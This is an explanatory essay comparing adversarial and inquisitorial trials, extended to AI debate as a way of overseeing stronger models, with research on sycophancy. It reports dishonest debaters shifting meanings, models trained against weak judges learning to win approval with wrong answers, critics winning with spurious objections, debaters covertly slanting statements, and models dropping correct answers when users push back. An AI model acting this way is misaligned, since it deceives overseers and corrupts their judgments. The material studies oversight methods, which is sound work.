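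The constitutional dispute shows that having lawyers ask the questions achieves little if the judge can still convict on the statements those questions were meant to test. It does not show whether Italian verdicts became more accurate. *The Frustrated Turn to Adversarial Procedure in Italy* considers the adversarial model fully accepted but better in concept than in practice, and calls for much greater resources. The code also introduced ways to avoid a full trial. Under the original rules that Schünemann describes, the prosecutor and defendant could agree on a sentence of up to two years, after a reduction of up to a third. A defendant can also ask for an abbreviated trial, in which the judge decides mainly from the prosecutor's file and reduces the sentence after a conviction. By insisting on a full trial, Daniel could keep that file from the judge and have the chance to question Ruth,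 but he would risk a longer sentence.

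## Which system finds more of the truth

Nobody can say whether Italy's verdicts became more accurate after the reform, and comparisons between countries have the same problem. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by using laboratory experiments and mathematical models of how the parties to a dispute behave.

### Why national figures cannot settle it

A high conviction rate can mean that courts believe prosecutors too readily, or that prosecutors drop their weak cases. Suppose police in two countries each arrest 100 suspects, of whom 80 are guilty. Prosecutors in the first country take only the 60 strongest cases to trial and win 57 of them, a rate of 95%. Prosecutors in the second must try all 100 and win 75. These figures do not show which country convicts more innocent people. Guilty pleas and negotiated confessions make conviction rates even harder to interpret, because they add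 convictions without testing any witness.

Exoneration counts depend on how hard people look for mistakes. A country that keeps biological samples for decades and readily reopens old cases will find more wrongful convictions than one that does neither. Some appeal courts hear witnesses again and may correct an error before it would count as an exoneration. No country has a list of the guilty people its courts have acquitted.

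Comparing one country before and after it changes systems removes some of these differences. Since the early 1990s, most Latin American countries have moved from inquisitorial to adversarial procedure. *Randomization Inference for Before-and-After Studies with Multiple Units* (2024) examines the reform in Uruguay, which public officials blamed for a rise in insecurity. But crime figures don't measure whether courts convicted the right people. The reform also put prosecutors instead of judges in charge of investigations and gave the police new rules, so even a perfect count of wrongful convictions would not isolate the effect of changing who questions witnesses.

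### Law students who bought facts

In the early 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began comparing the two systems in the laboratory. For *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a case about a tavern fight. One man had knocked another down, and the man who was knocked down had stabbed him with a piece of glass, perhaps in self-defence.

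The students bought facts about the case in five rounds, at a rising price, and then chose which ones to pass to the judge. Half were partisans, each of whom represented one of the men and earned more if he won. The rest were neutral students who were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The researchers also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found were favourable to that student's side.

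Partisans searched harder than neutral lawyers only when the facts were against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour, they bought about 26 facts each, compared with about 20 for neutral lawyers. Partisans held back almost everything that hurt their side, while neutral lawyers passed on a fair sample. The table shows the balance of evidence that would have reached the judge, with the first party's share first.

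| Facts the lawyers found | Two neutral lawyers | Partisan for the first party, neutral opponent | Two opposed partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |
| 75–25 | 75–25 | 88–12 | 64–36 |

Two partisans therefore made a lopsided case look closer than it was, because the one with the weaker case bought more facts. That partisan bought an average of 27.5, of which about 7 would have helped their side, while the opponent bought 17, of which about 13 would have helped. If each passed on only the helpful facts, the judge would see a balance of about 35–65. If they had bought equal numbers, the balance would have stayed at 25–75.

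Whether this tilt brings the judge closer to the truth depends on the evidence nobody has found. If the evidence as a whole is evenly balanced and the lawyers happened to find a lopsided part of it, 36–64 is nearer the truth than 25–75. If 25–75 is accurate, the tilt understates the strength of the better case, as Lind and colleagues acknowledge. The tilt also helps whichever side is weaker, so a prosecutor with a poor case benefits as much as a defendant with one. The judge would have received about the same number of different facts (18 to 20) under every arrangement, which is evidence against the common claim that partisan lawyers uncover more facts.

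In an experiment published in 1972, the same three researchers led participants to expect a particular verdict. They reported that this expectation had less influence when two opposing lawyers presented the facts than when one neutral person did. This finding gives some support to Schünemann's worry about judges who have read the dossier.

Neither experiment reproduces a real inquisitorial trial, because the decision-maker had no file and did not ask the questions. The 1973 experiment had no verdict, and the researchers paired the students afterwards because a student's supposed opponent was not always present. Every fact was also true, and nobody could challenge it by questioning a witness. The results are useful evidence about what lawyers look for and leave out, but not about whether cross-examination works.

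### Who knows about the hidden fact

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek, 2000) measured how often a decisive hidden fact came out under each procedure. The inquisitorial procedure revealed the fact more often when only one party knew about it, while the adversarial procedure did so more often when the other party had information that pointed to it.

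A likely reason is that an opponent with a clue knows where to look and has a strong motive to do so. If Daniel's lawyer has heard that Ruth's car was across town, the lawyer will pursue this harder than a judge who has a dozen other matters to cover. Without a clue, the lawyer's motive gives no advantage over the judge. So a rule that makes the police hand over their file may matter as much to an adversarial trial as the right to ask questions.

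### Feeling fair and being accurate

Participants in Thibaut and Walker's research tended to prefer adversarial procedure and think it fairer. But their paper *A Theory of Procedure* (1978) argues that adversarial procedure is better suited to dividing things justly between people whose interests conflict, and inquisitorial procedure to finding the truth. Their work is therefore a poor basis for claiming that adversarial trials are more accurate.

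Litigants' opinions do not settle the matter either, because someone who says that an adversarial trial missed the truth may mainly be reacting to who lost. In the second of two studies in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, Sevier (2014) found that people's views of how much truth and justice an adversarial procedure had produced depended heavily on the outcome, while their views of inquisitorial procedure did not.

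### How opposed parties can inform a naive judge

Economists have worked out what self-interested parties would tell a judge under various assumptions. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), Milgrom and Roberts considered parties who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. In the simplest case, both parties know all the facts, and an unsophisticated judge believes whatever they prove without wondering what they have left out.

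Suppose the prosecutor proves that Daniel's fingerprint was on the bakery's till, and the judge leans towards conviction. Daniel's lawyer proves that he worked there the week before, and the judge leans towards acquittal. The prosecutor then proves that someone scrubbed the till on the afternoon before the burglary. At each step, the side that is losing presents evidence if it has any that would change the judge's mind.

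Suppose this exchange stopped at a verdict the judge would not reach after hearing everything. The losing side could win by revealing all it knew, so it would not have stopped. The exchange can therefore end only at the verdict the full facts support, even if the judge never hears some of them.

This works only if the parties' interests are opposed enough that at least one of them would gain from correcting any wrong decision. If two companies in a dispute over a late delivery have also been fixing prices together, neither will mention the price-fixing. Both parties must also know the facts. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between the parties is generally not enough when the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed. A sophisticated judge may not need competition at all. If the judge knows what proof a party ought to have and assumes the worst when it is missing, even a single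 party has to produce it.

### What a judge can learn from silence

Assuming the worst is unfair to a party who has no proof, but a judge still has to decide such cases. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) examined experimental proceedings in which the decisive fact never came out. They were testing a prediction from Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) that adversarial and inquisitorial procedures would treat silence differently.

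Shin compared a judge who investigates alone with one who hears two opposed parties, either of whom may be uninformed. Even when the investigating judge was as well informed as the parties were on average, hearing the parties was better, because the judge could also learn from a party's silence.

In a simplified case, the baker's insurer refuses to pay for the burglary, saying that he left the back door unlocked. Before any evidence is heard, it is equally likely that he locked the door or left it unlocked. If he locked it, he has a 90% chance of being able to prove it from his alarm records. If he did not, the insurer has a 50% chance of being able to prove that. A judge who investigates alone finds the answer 70% of the time, the average of the two.

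The investigating judge has to guess in 30% of cases and gets half of those wrong, for an error rate of 15%. A judge who hears the parties can rule against the baker whenever neither side has proof, because a baker who had locked the door could probably have proved it. This judge errs only when the baker locked the door but can't prove it, which happens in 5% of cases.

The advantage depends on putting the burden of proof on the right party. If the judge ruled against the insurer when neither side had proof, the error rate would be 25%, higher than if the judge investigated alone. In this simplified case, the advantage also disappears if each party has a 70% chance of finding proof. Shin (1996), the working-paper version, traces the benefit to increasing returns from a party's information. In this example, giving the baker perfect records would cut the error rate from 5% to zero, but raising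 the insurer's chance of finding proof from 50% to 60% would not change it.

Criminal courts deliberately give up some of this advantage. Daniel may be much better placed than the police to show where he was that night, but the prosecution still bears the burden of proof, and American jurors may not hold his silence at trial against him. More guilty people go free as a result, which courts accept to protect innocent people who cannot prove where they were. The argument therefore fits commercial arbitration better than criminal trials.

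### Why two advocates can be cheaper than one investigator

Someone has to find the evidence before anyone can reveal or hide it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued that two partisans can be cheaper to motivate than one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates Dewatripont and Tirole's model, which has three possible decisions.

In Ruth and Daniel's quarrel over the fence, the court can move the fence into Daniel's garden, move it into Ruth's, or leave it alone. An old deed might support Ruth, and an old survey might support Daniel. Looking for either document takes £300 worth of work and succeeds one time in four. If only one turns up, the court moves the fence in favour of the person it supports. If both or neither turn up, the fence stays where it is. Nobody can check how hard anyone searched, so the searchers' pay can depend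 only on the court's decision.

First, suppose each neighbour has an advocate. Ruth's advocate earns a bonus if the fence moves in Ruth's favour, which requires finding the deed (a chance of 1/4) while Daniel's advocate fails to find the survey (3/4). The chance of both is 3/16, so a bonus of £1,600 is worth £300 on average, which just covers the cost of the search. The same is true for Daniel's advocate, so both searches get done for an average total of £600 in bonuses.

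Now suppose one investigator is responsible for both searches and earns a bonus whenever the fence moves. With a bonus of £1,600, doing both searches earns £600 on average and costs £600 of work, so the investigator gains nothing. Doing only one earns £400 on average and costs £300, for a gain of £100. The investigator will therefore skip the second search, which could turn up a document that cancels the first and loses the bonus. The bonus must rise to £2,400 before doing both is as profitable as doing one. The average payment for both searches is then £900, which is £300 more than the work costs.

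If a search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, the bonuses needed are:

advocate: *K* / [*x*(1 − *x*)]

investigator: *K* / [*x*(1 − 2*x*)]

The investigator's bonus must grow without limit as *x* approaches one half, and beyond that point no bonus will work. Paying the investigator when the fence stays put does not help, since someone who did nothing would also collect that money.

Beniers and colleagues add that timing matters. If Ruth's advocate finds the deed early, Daniel's advocate can at best keep the fence where it is. That earns him no bonus, so he may stop looking. If one side finishes first, the court can solve this by offering the second advocate a reward for defending the fence's present position. Trials also usually hear one side first, though for other reasons.

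The argument is weakest where it assumes that only the decision can be rewarded. Judges draw salaries, care about their reputations and, in Germany, must write reasons that a higher court can review. The neutral students in the 1973 experiment bought between 19 and 24 facts on average, although each purchase used up points they believed were worth money and the verdict could not earn them anything. The sacrifice was small and made in a laboratory, but it suggests that some people will look for evidence on both sides without a bonus. The model is more convincing for a tired official who has hundreds of files and whose superiors see only the result.

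### When one side has less money

The two-advocate system loses its advantage if Daniel cannot afford an advocate. Nobody then looks for the survey, so Ruth wins whenever her advocate finds the deed, and Daniel never wins. Daniel's lack of an advocate changes the outcome in a quarter of such disputes, always in Ruth's favour. The neutral investigator costs £300 more but searches for both documents.

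*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) reached a similar conclusion with a general model. In the model, adversarial procedure always achieved a given level of justice at a lower social cost. Inquisitorial procedure could still be better because the state controls all the spending on investigation, whereas a defendant's wealth limits investigation in an adversarial system. The low fees that Griffin reports for some court-appointed lawyers show how tight that limit can be.

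The richer side may also respond by gathering more evidence. *Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, models two adversaries who pay for public information to sway a decision-maker. When information becomes more expensive for one adversary, that adversary gathers less and the other gathers more. Laboratory participants behaved much as the model predicted, with mistakes in about 15% of decisions.

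Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treat an adversarial court as comparing the most favourable item from each party, and an inquisitorial court as averaging a neutral sample. Neither method is always better, because the parties know more but the neutral investigator is unbiased. However, comparing the best items skews the result towards the side that can search longer. A company that consults twenty experts will usually find a more favourable opinion than a patient who can afford two, even if all the experts are honest. A judge who sees only each side's best evidence may not notice that one side searched longer.

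State investigation does not remove the problem entirely. If the German police never look for the car-park receipt, a poor defendant still has nobody else to look for it. Equal ability is easier to arrange in AI debate because the same model can argue both sides, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out.

### When parties can lie

All of these arguments for advocates depend on the evidence being genuine. Courts cannot assume that it is, because witnesses lie and even experts with a duty to be impartial can lean towards whoever pays them. UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* describes an experiment in which forensic experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate sex offenders as more dangerous than did experts who believed they were working for the defence.

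Shin warned that his result might not hold if evidence was not fully verifiable, and Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, showed that he was right. In Vaccari's model, both parties know the truth and can misreport it, but bigger lies are more burdensome to tell. The parties sometimes tell the truth and sometimes exaggerate, so the judge sometimes decides wrongly. A judge who investigated well enough would do better, but a good enough investigator will beat any imperfect method, so this proves only that inquisitorial procedure can find more of the truth, not that it usually does.

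Hearing two parties who may both lie can still be better than hearing one. Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, found that each party distorts the evidence less when both testify than when only one does. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, found that adding an opposed source helps the decision-maker if that source has enough to lose by lying, because it can then challenge the first source's lies without telling many of its own. But a sceptical enough listener can do better with one source than with two. The order of speaking may also matter. In *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022), the parties report publicly in turn, the first report determines how much the second party must prove, and both end up telling the truth.

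Cross-examination is one thing that can make lying risky. Pigott suffered heavily for his forgery because Russell had the letter to the archbishop. A liar whose story leaves no records has much less to fear, so in that case these models give less reason to prefer two partisans. The advantage of adversarial procedure therefore depends partly on how often cross-examiners have evidence like Russell's.

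### When telling the truth is expensive

Honest evidence can be expensive to produce, because lawyers have to find documents, sort them and pay experts to explain them. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, show that when this is so, adding an opposed party can leave the judge worse off. Suppose Daniel's lawyer has a mildly helpful expert report that would cost thousands of pounds to present. Without it, the judge will think Daniel's case is weaker than it is. With no opponent, the lawyer might pay to present the report. But if the other side's evidence will probably bring the judge closer to the truth anyway, the lawyer has less to gain from the report and may save the money. When both sides reason this way, the judge can learn less from two parties than from one.

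Penalties for hiding evidence have the opposite effect. A party hides a damaging report to make its case look stronger than it is. An opponent's evidence will probably correct some of that false impression, so the party gains less from hiding the report and the risk of a penalty is more likely to deter it. Kartik and colleagues find that, with such penalties, an additional party always helps the judge, both by providing its own evidence and by making the others disclose more.

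Advocates may still be useful where these models favour a neutral investigator, because judges can abuse their power. Palumbo (2000), in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, argues that when judges have wide discretion, the parties should gather the information. They may manipulate it, but they also have a reason to expose a judge who ignores it. If the presiding judge dislikes Daniel, a neutral investigator has little to gain by objecting, but Daniel's lawyer has a reason to object because Daniel may go to prison.

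## AI debate and the cross-examination of models

Opposed advocates can also help a judge who is fair but knows much less than they do. AI developers need such help when they train a model by rewarding answers that a person judges to be good. The person may miss a subtle fault in a large computer program, for example, and the model may then learn to produce answers that only look good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed making two models compete for the reward. The models argue for opposing answers in short, alternating statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

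The proposal depends on a lie being harder to defend than to refute. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one model that has written complicated software and another that looks for faults in it. The second model says that a function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first traces the calculation to defend it, and the second picks out one step that relies on a library of existing code. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

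### What the complexity result means

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem about an idealised debate, in which a program that can only do quick calculations replaces the human judge. Working alone, this program can settle only questions it can answer in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Given an easily checked solution, such as a completed sudoku, it can also settle questions in a larger class called NP. After a debate between two perfect players, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, though doing so might take longer than the age of the universe.

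Chess illustrates the idea behind AI debate. An expert who says that White can force a win from some position can show the judge a game in which White wins, but this doesn't prove the claim, because Black may have missed a better move. If two perfect players start from that position, the judge only needs to see who wins and can ignore the millions of other games they could have played.

Real players make mistakes, so the result of one game proves much less. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a comparison of several proposals for supervising AI, explains that the judge may be unable to verify the answer and has to trust it on the assumption that the players are perfect. One reader objected that nobody can build machines that play perfectly on the hardest of these questions. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research should focus on what a model can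 learn from debate. The theorem is a reason to try debate, but it doesn't predict how well a particular pair of models will do.

### Questioning an earlier copy

In late 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the models. The questions were physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, but Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that debates remained unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or changed the meaning of their words to suit each new attack.

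The team responded with a form of cross-examination. Instead of making an argument, a debater may write a short question about any earlier statement by its opponent. A copy of the opponent from just after it made that statement answers the question, so the copy has not seen any later attack. The debater can ask the same question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

In an example adapted from theirs, model A claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports this with two smaller claims, that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the second claim is true, but A has counted 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, A counts no prime twice, but the second claim is false because only 7 is left.

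Without cross-examination, model A can wait until model B attacks before settling whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If B attacks the second claim, A answers that 5 was included, and if B attacks the addition, A answers that it wasn't. Under the new rule, B first asks an earlier copy of A whether 5 is included. The copy can't pick the safe meaning because it hasn't been shown B's attack. If it answers yes, B attacks the addition, and if it answers no, B attacks the second claim. If A later changes the definition, B shows the judge the copy's answer.

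This is the commit-and-contradict method Russell used on Pigott, with a copy in place of a document. The nearest equivalent in Ruth's trial is her signed police statement, which also dates from before she heard the defence but, unlike the copy, cannot answer new questions.

The rule also resembles the separation of the elders in the story of Susanna, except that it separates a model from its own later self. It has the same weakness, because a model that settles on one consistent false story will give the same answer every time, and the opponent then has to find where the story is false.

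Letting a debater choose among ten answers could also hurt an honest model. If the model misstates its own meaning 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten answers will contradict the rest is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A judge who saw only that answer could take a mistake for a lie. Showing the judge all ten answers would largely solve this problem.

### What the rule adds in theory

Barnes and colleagues state that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. This larger class includes questions whose solutions may be far too long for the judge to read and take correspondingly long to check.

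Their sketch of the reason starts with an enormous calculation about which A has lied. B wants to know whether the error is in the first half or the second, but a full description of the halfway point would not fit in the debate. With cross-examination, B can ask a copy of A from the start of the debate about any single digit at any step. This in effect commits A to a complete record of the calculation, although nobody writes it down. B can keep halving the disputed part until one step remains, which takes about 20 halvings for a million steps. If A later gives a different value for that step, B can show the judge the contradiction.

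The result fits what computer scientists proved around 1990 about ordinary interactive proofs. A quick checker can settle the questions in PSPACE by questioning one all-powerful but untrustworthy prover, and those in NEXP by questioning two and keeping them apart. Separating witnesses therefore has a precise mathematical counterpart. Like the original theorem, the result for debate assumes perfect play, so B must be able to find an error anywhere in the calculation and predict what the copies of A will say.

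### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters can't always find the error in a bad argument. Barnes once played both sides in a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because its conclusion would have made a perpetual motion machine possible, but could not say which step was wrong. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not point to a flaw.

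Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A falsely claims that the number is prime, and supports the claim by dividing the smaller numbers into ranges and saying that none contains a factor. Both models can use a quick test to establish that a factor exists, but finding it could take longer than either can manage. B has to guess which range to challenge, A divides that range again, and B has to guess again. If A makes ten ranges each time and B has a one-in-ten chance of choosing correctly, B will choose correctly six times in a row in only one debate in a million.

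Questioning a copy of A does not help, because the copy doesn't know where the factor is either. Epstein's mistaken eyewitness poses a similar problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely these are to be true, separately and together. The prover must then pick a smaller claim whose estimate it considers wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a human can judge directly. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses if it didn't. In the last round, the error is measured against the human's judgment, and in earlier rounds against the estimator's next set of estimates.

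Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true but adds that they are not all true. If the prover picks a part at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the other, for an average of

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying that 90% is too high also gains nothing on average. Under the earlier rules, an opponent who could only guess would have missed the flaw nine times in ten. The new protocol puts the burden of proof on the model that makes the claim, much as a criminal court puts it on the prosecution.

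### When an honest prover can win

The protocol's guarantee that an honest prover can win holds only if the prover knows the answers to all the smaller claims and the human judgment at the end is right. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

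If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, because a single error placed at random has only a 1/100 chance of affecting any given step but always ruins the conclusion. Many good arguments are long chains of this kind. If the prover can't find a more stable argument for the same conclusion, the protocol will reject a true claim, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as the safer error.

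An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover even without stability, but only on average over many questions, and it needs more computing power than the prover. The current version of the main theorem corrects an error in an early version's definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. The opponent can win by showing that an argument is too fragile, or it can choose part of the argument to check. Suppose a model's answer is that most papers in a field support some method, and it counts two-thirds of them as support. If most papers actually don't support the method, at least a sixth of all the papers must be false examples. An opponent who checks a random paper from those the model counted as support then has at least a 25% chance of finding a false example.

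If the argument has five levels like this, the chance of following a lie all the way down is at least (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, so about 5,000 repetitions would almost certainly expose the lie. With 99 papers at each level, checking everything would require examining about 9.5 billion claims. If the model had said that only 50 of 99 papers supported the method, one false example would overturn the conclusion, and the opponent could win by pointing this out. Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every individual question, a stronger guarantee than the earlier one.

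These guarantees leave largely open whether training will find the honest strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. Instead of becoming reliably truthful, the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou argue that the models' size was not the only cause. But they started from a model with about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and some of its outputs did not contain a valid probability. The experiment shows that training can fail, but it is weak evidence about what a much stronger model would do.

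### Gains from quoting hidden text

The best-known early experiments gave debaters a story that the judge could not read. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that judges answered questions about such stories more accurately after a debate between people than after a consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models also helped weaker judges, especially when the researchers selected for persuasive arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from training models to win debates.

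The benefit may have come partly from the quotations. A judge who has never seen a story learns something from any accurate extract, even if the argument around it is poor. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge, and found smaller and less consistent gains.

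Similarly, the car-park receipt would help the jury whether or not Daniel's lawyer asked good questions about it. Bringing out hidden evidence is useful, but it doesn't prove that argument helps a judge reason better.

### Gains from argument alone

More recent experiments have tested argument without hiding any information from the judge. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A critic, played by the same model, then agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five pairings of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher after hearing the critic than after a consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. They accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more right ones. Most mock-juror experiments on cross-examination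 failed to find this kind of improvement in discrimination.

In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge did less checking after receiving the criticism. The judge summarised the criticism as if it were testimony instead of verifying it. With only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

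Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, so the judges benefited mainly from one independent criticism, which is closer to a second opinion than to cross-examination. The research group Arcadia Alignment got a similar result when it generated many solutions and criticisms and selected the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic usually led to more accurate solutions, but selecting the most effective criticisms added nothing detectable. The main experiments used only 28 questions, so they could have missed a modest benefit from selection.

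Debate may matter more during training, when a model has many chances to learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Preventing the later decline is more important than this small two-point gain, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

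The benefit depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer ones. In a parallel experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe, solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kassin's mock jurors similarly lost faith in an expert after a baseless question about his reputation.

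Evidence about human judges is more limited. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The change after a consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%, was not significant.

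This is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started below 50%, so some of its gain could have come from people guessing again, while the consultancy group could not have gained this way. The consultant also argued for the wrong answer in half the sessions, so it could not have been expected to help much. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

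None of these 2026 experiments let a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. The evidence that this rule works in practice still comes mainly from Barnes and colleagues' own debates, where it seemed promising.

### Which courtroom conditions carry over

AI debate can meet some of the conditions of the economic models of advocacy because the debaters have opposed interests and equal ability. But equal ability does not guarantee a balanced contest, as the long-winded critic showed.

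In court, however, the witness and the advocate are different people. Ruth has no stake in the verdict unless she is lying, and the lawyer who questions her did not see the burglary. An AI debater is both advocate and witness, and training may reward it for defending a falsehood. It doesn't get tired during ten rounds of questioning, although it may still change its answer under pressure. Developers can also restore an earlier copy of the model and question that, whereas a court can't question Ruth as she was before she talked to her neighbours.

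In both AI debate and court, it matters whether the judge or jury can check what each side says. When a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through that input, but a juror can't check a claim about the night of the burglary in the same way. The clearest gains from argument alone come from code, logic and mathematics. They are weak evidence of how well it would work in disputes over past events, where an AI judge would need independent evidence such as the car-park receipt.

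Unlike courts, developers can test a judge on questions with known answers before relying on it. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

A judge may reach a correct verdict and still be left with a false impression of something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can slant each statement slightly and still win honestly. Over many rounds, these small choices can convey a good deal about a matter the judge never asked about. Holland and colleagues propose that the cross-examiner look for a persistent slant across rounds, which limits this strategy but does not rule out others.

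Two copies of one model also share the same mistakes. Daniel's lawyer may know that Ruth's car was across town even if Ruth has forgotten. But if both debaters learned the same false fact in training, neither has a basis for challenging it, and a less knowledgeable judge is unlikely to notice the error.

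## Whether AI models keep correct answers under challenge

An AI debater that drops a correct answer whenever its opponent objects will lose debates it should win. The basic test resembles the police-station experiments on children. Researchers ask a model a question whose answer they know, tell it that it is wrong or just ask "Are you sure?", and have it answer again. They use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to side with a user at the expense of the truth.

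In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran an early test of whether AI models keep correct answers when challenged. They told five AI assistants, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

Changed answers are a better measure than apologies, because a model can apologize without retracting its answer. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues put five different challenges to ten models. On average the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered accuracy about three times as much as "Are you absolutely certain about that?"

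Every model in that experiment was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by about 6 percentage points, because it had started at 88% and had few errors to fix. It may also have replaced some wrong answers with other wrong answers.

Models probably abandon correct answers partly because of how developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. When Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared, agreement with the user's views was one of the better predictors of which response people preferred. A model trained on such preferences learns to agree. But in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues found that raw models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, while models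 at every later stage of training did. Some of those stages come before training on preferences, so preferences are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Right and wrong answers counted separately

As with human witnesses, a challenge improves a model's accuracy if the model corrects more errors than it introduces. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often small open models did each on multiple-choice questions, and varied how many tokens (words or parts of words) they could write before answering again.

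| Model | Longest reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 tokens | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 points |
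| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points |

When they had room for a full reply, the Qwen models corrected far more errors and were more accurate after the challenge than before it. The changes for OLMo-2 could be due to chance.

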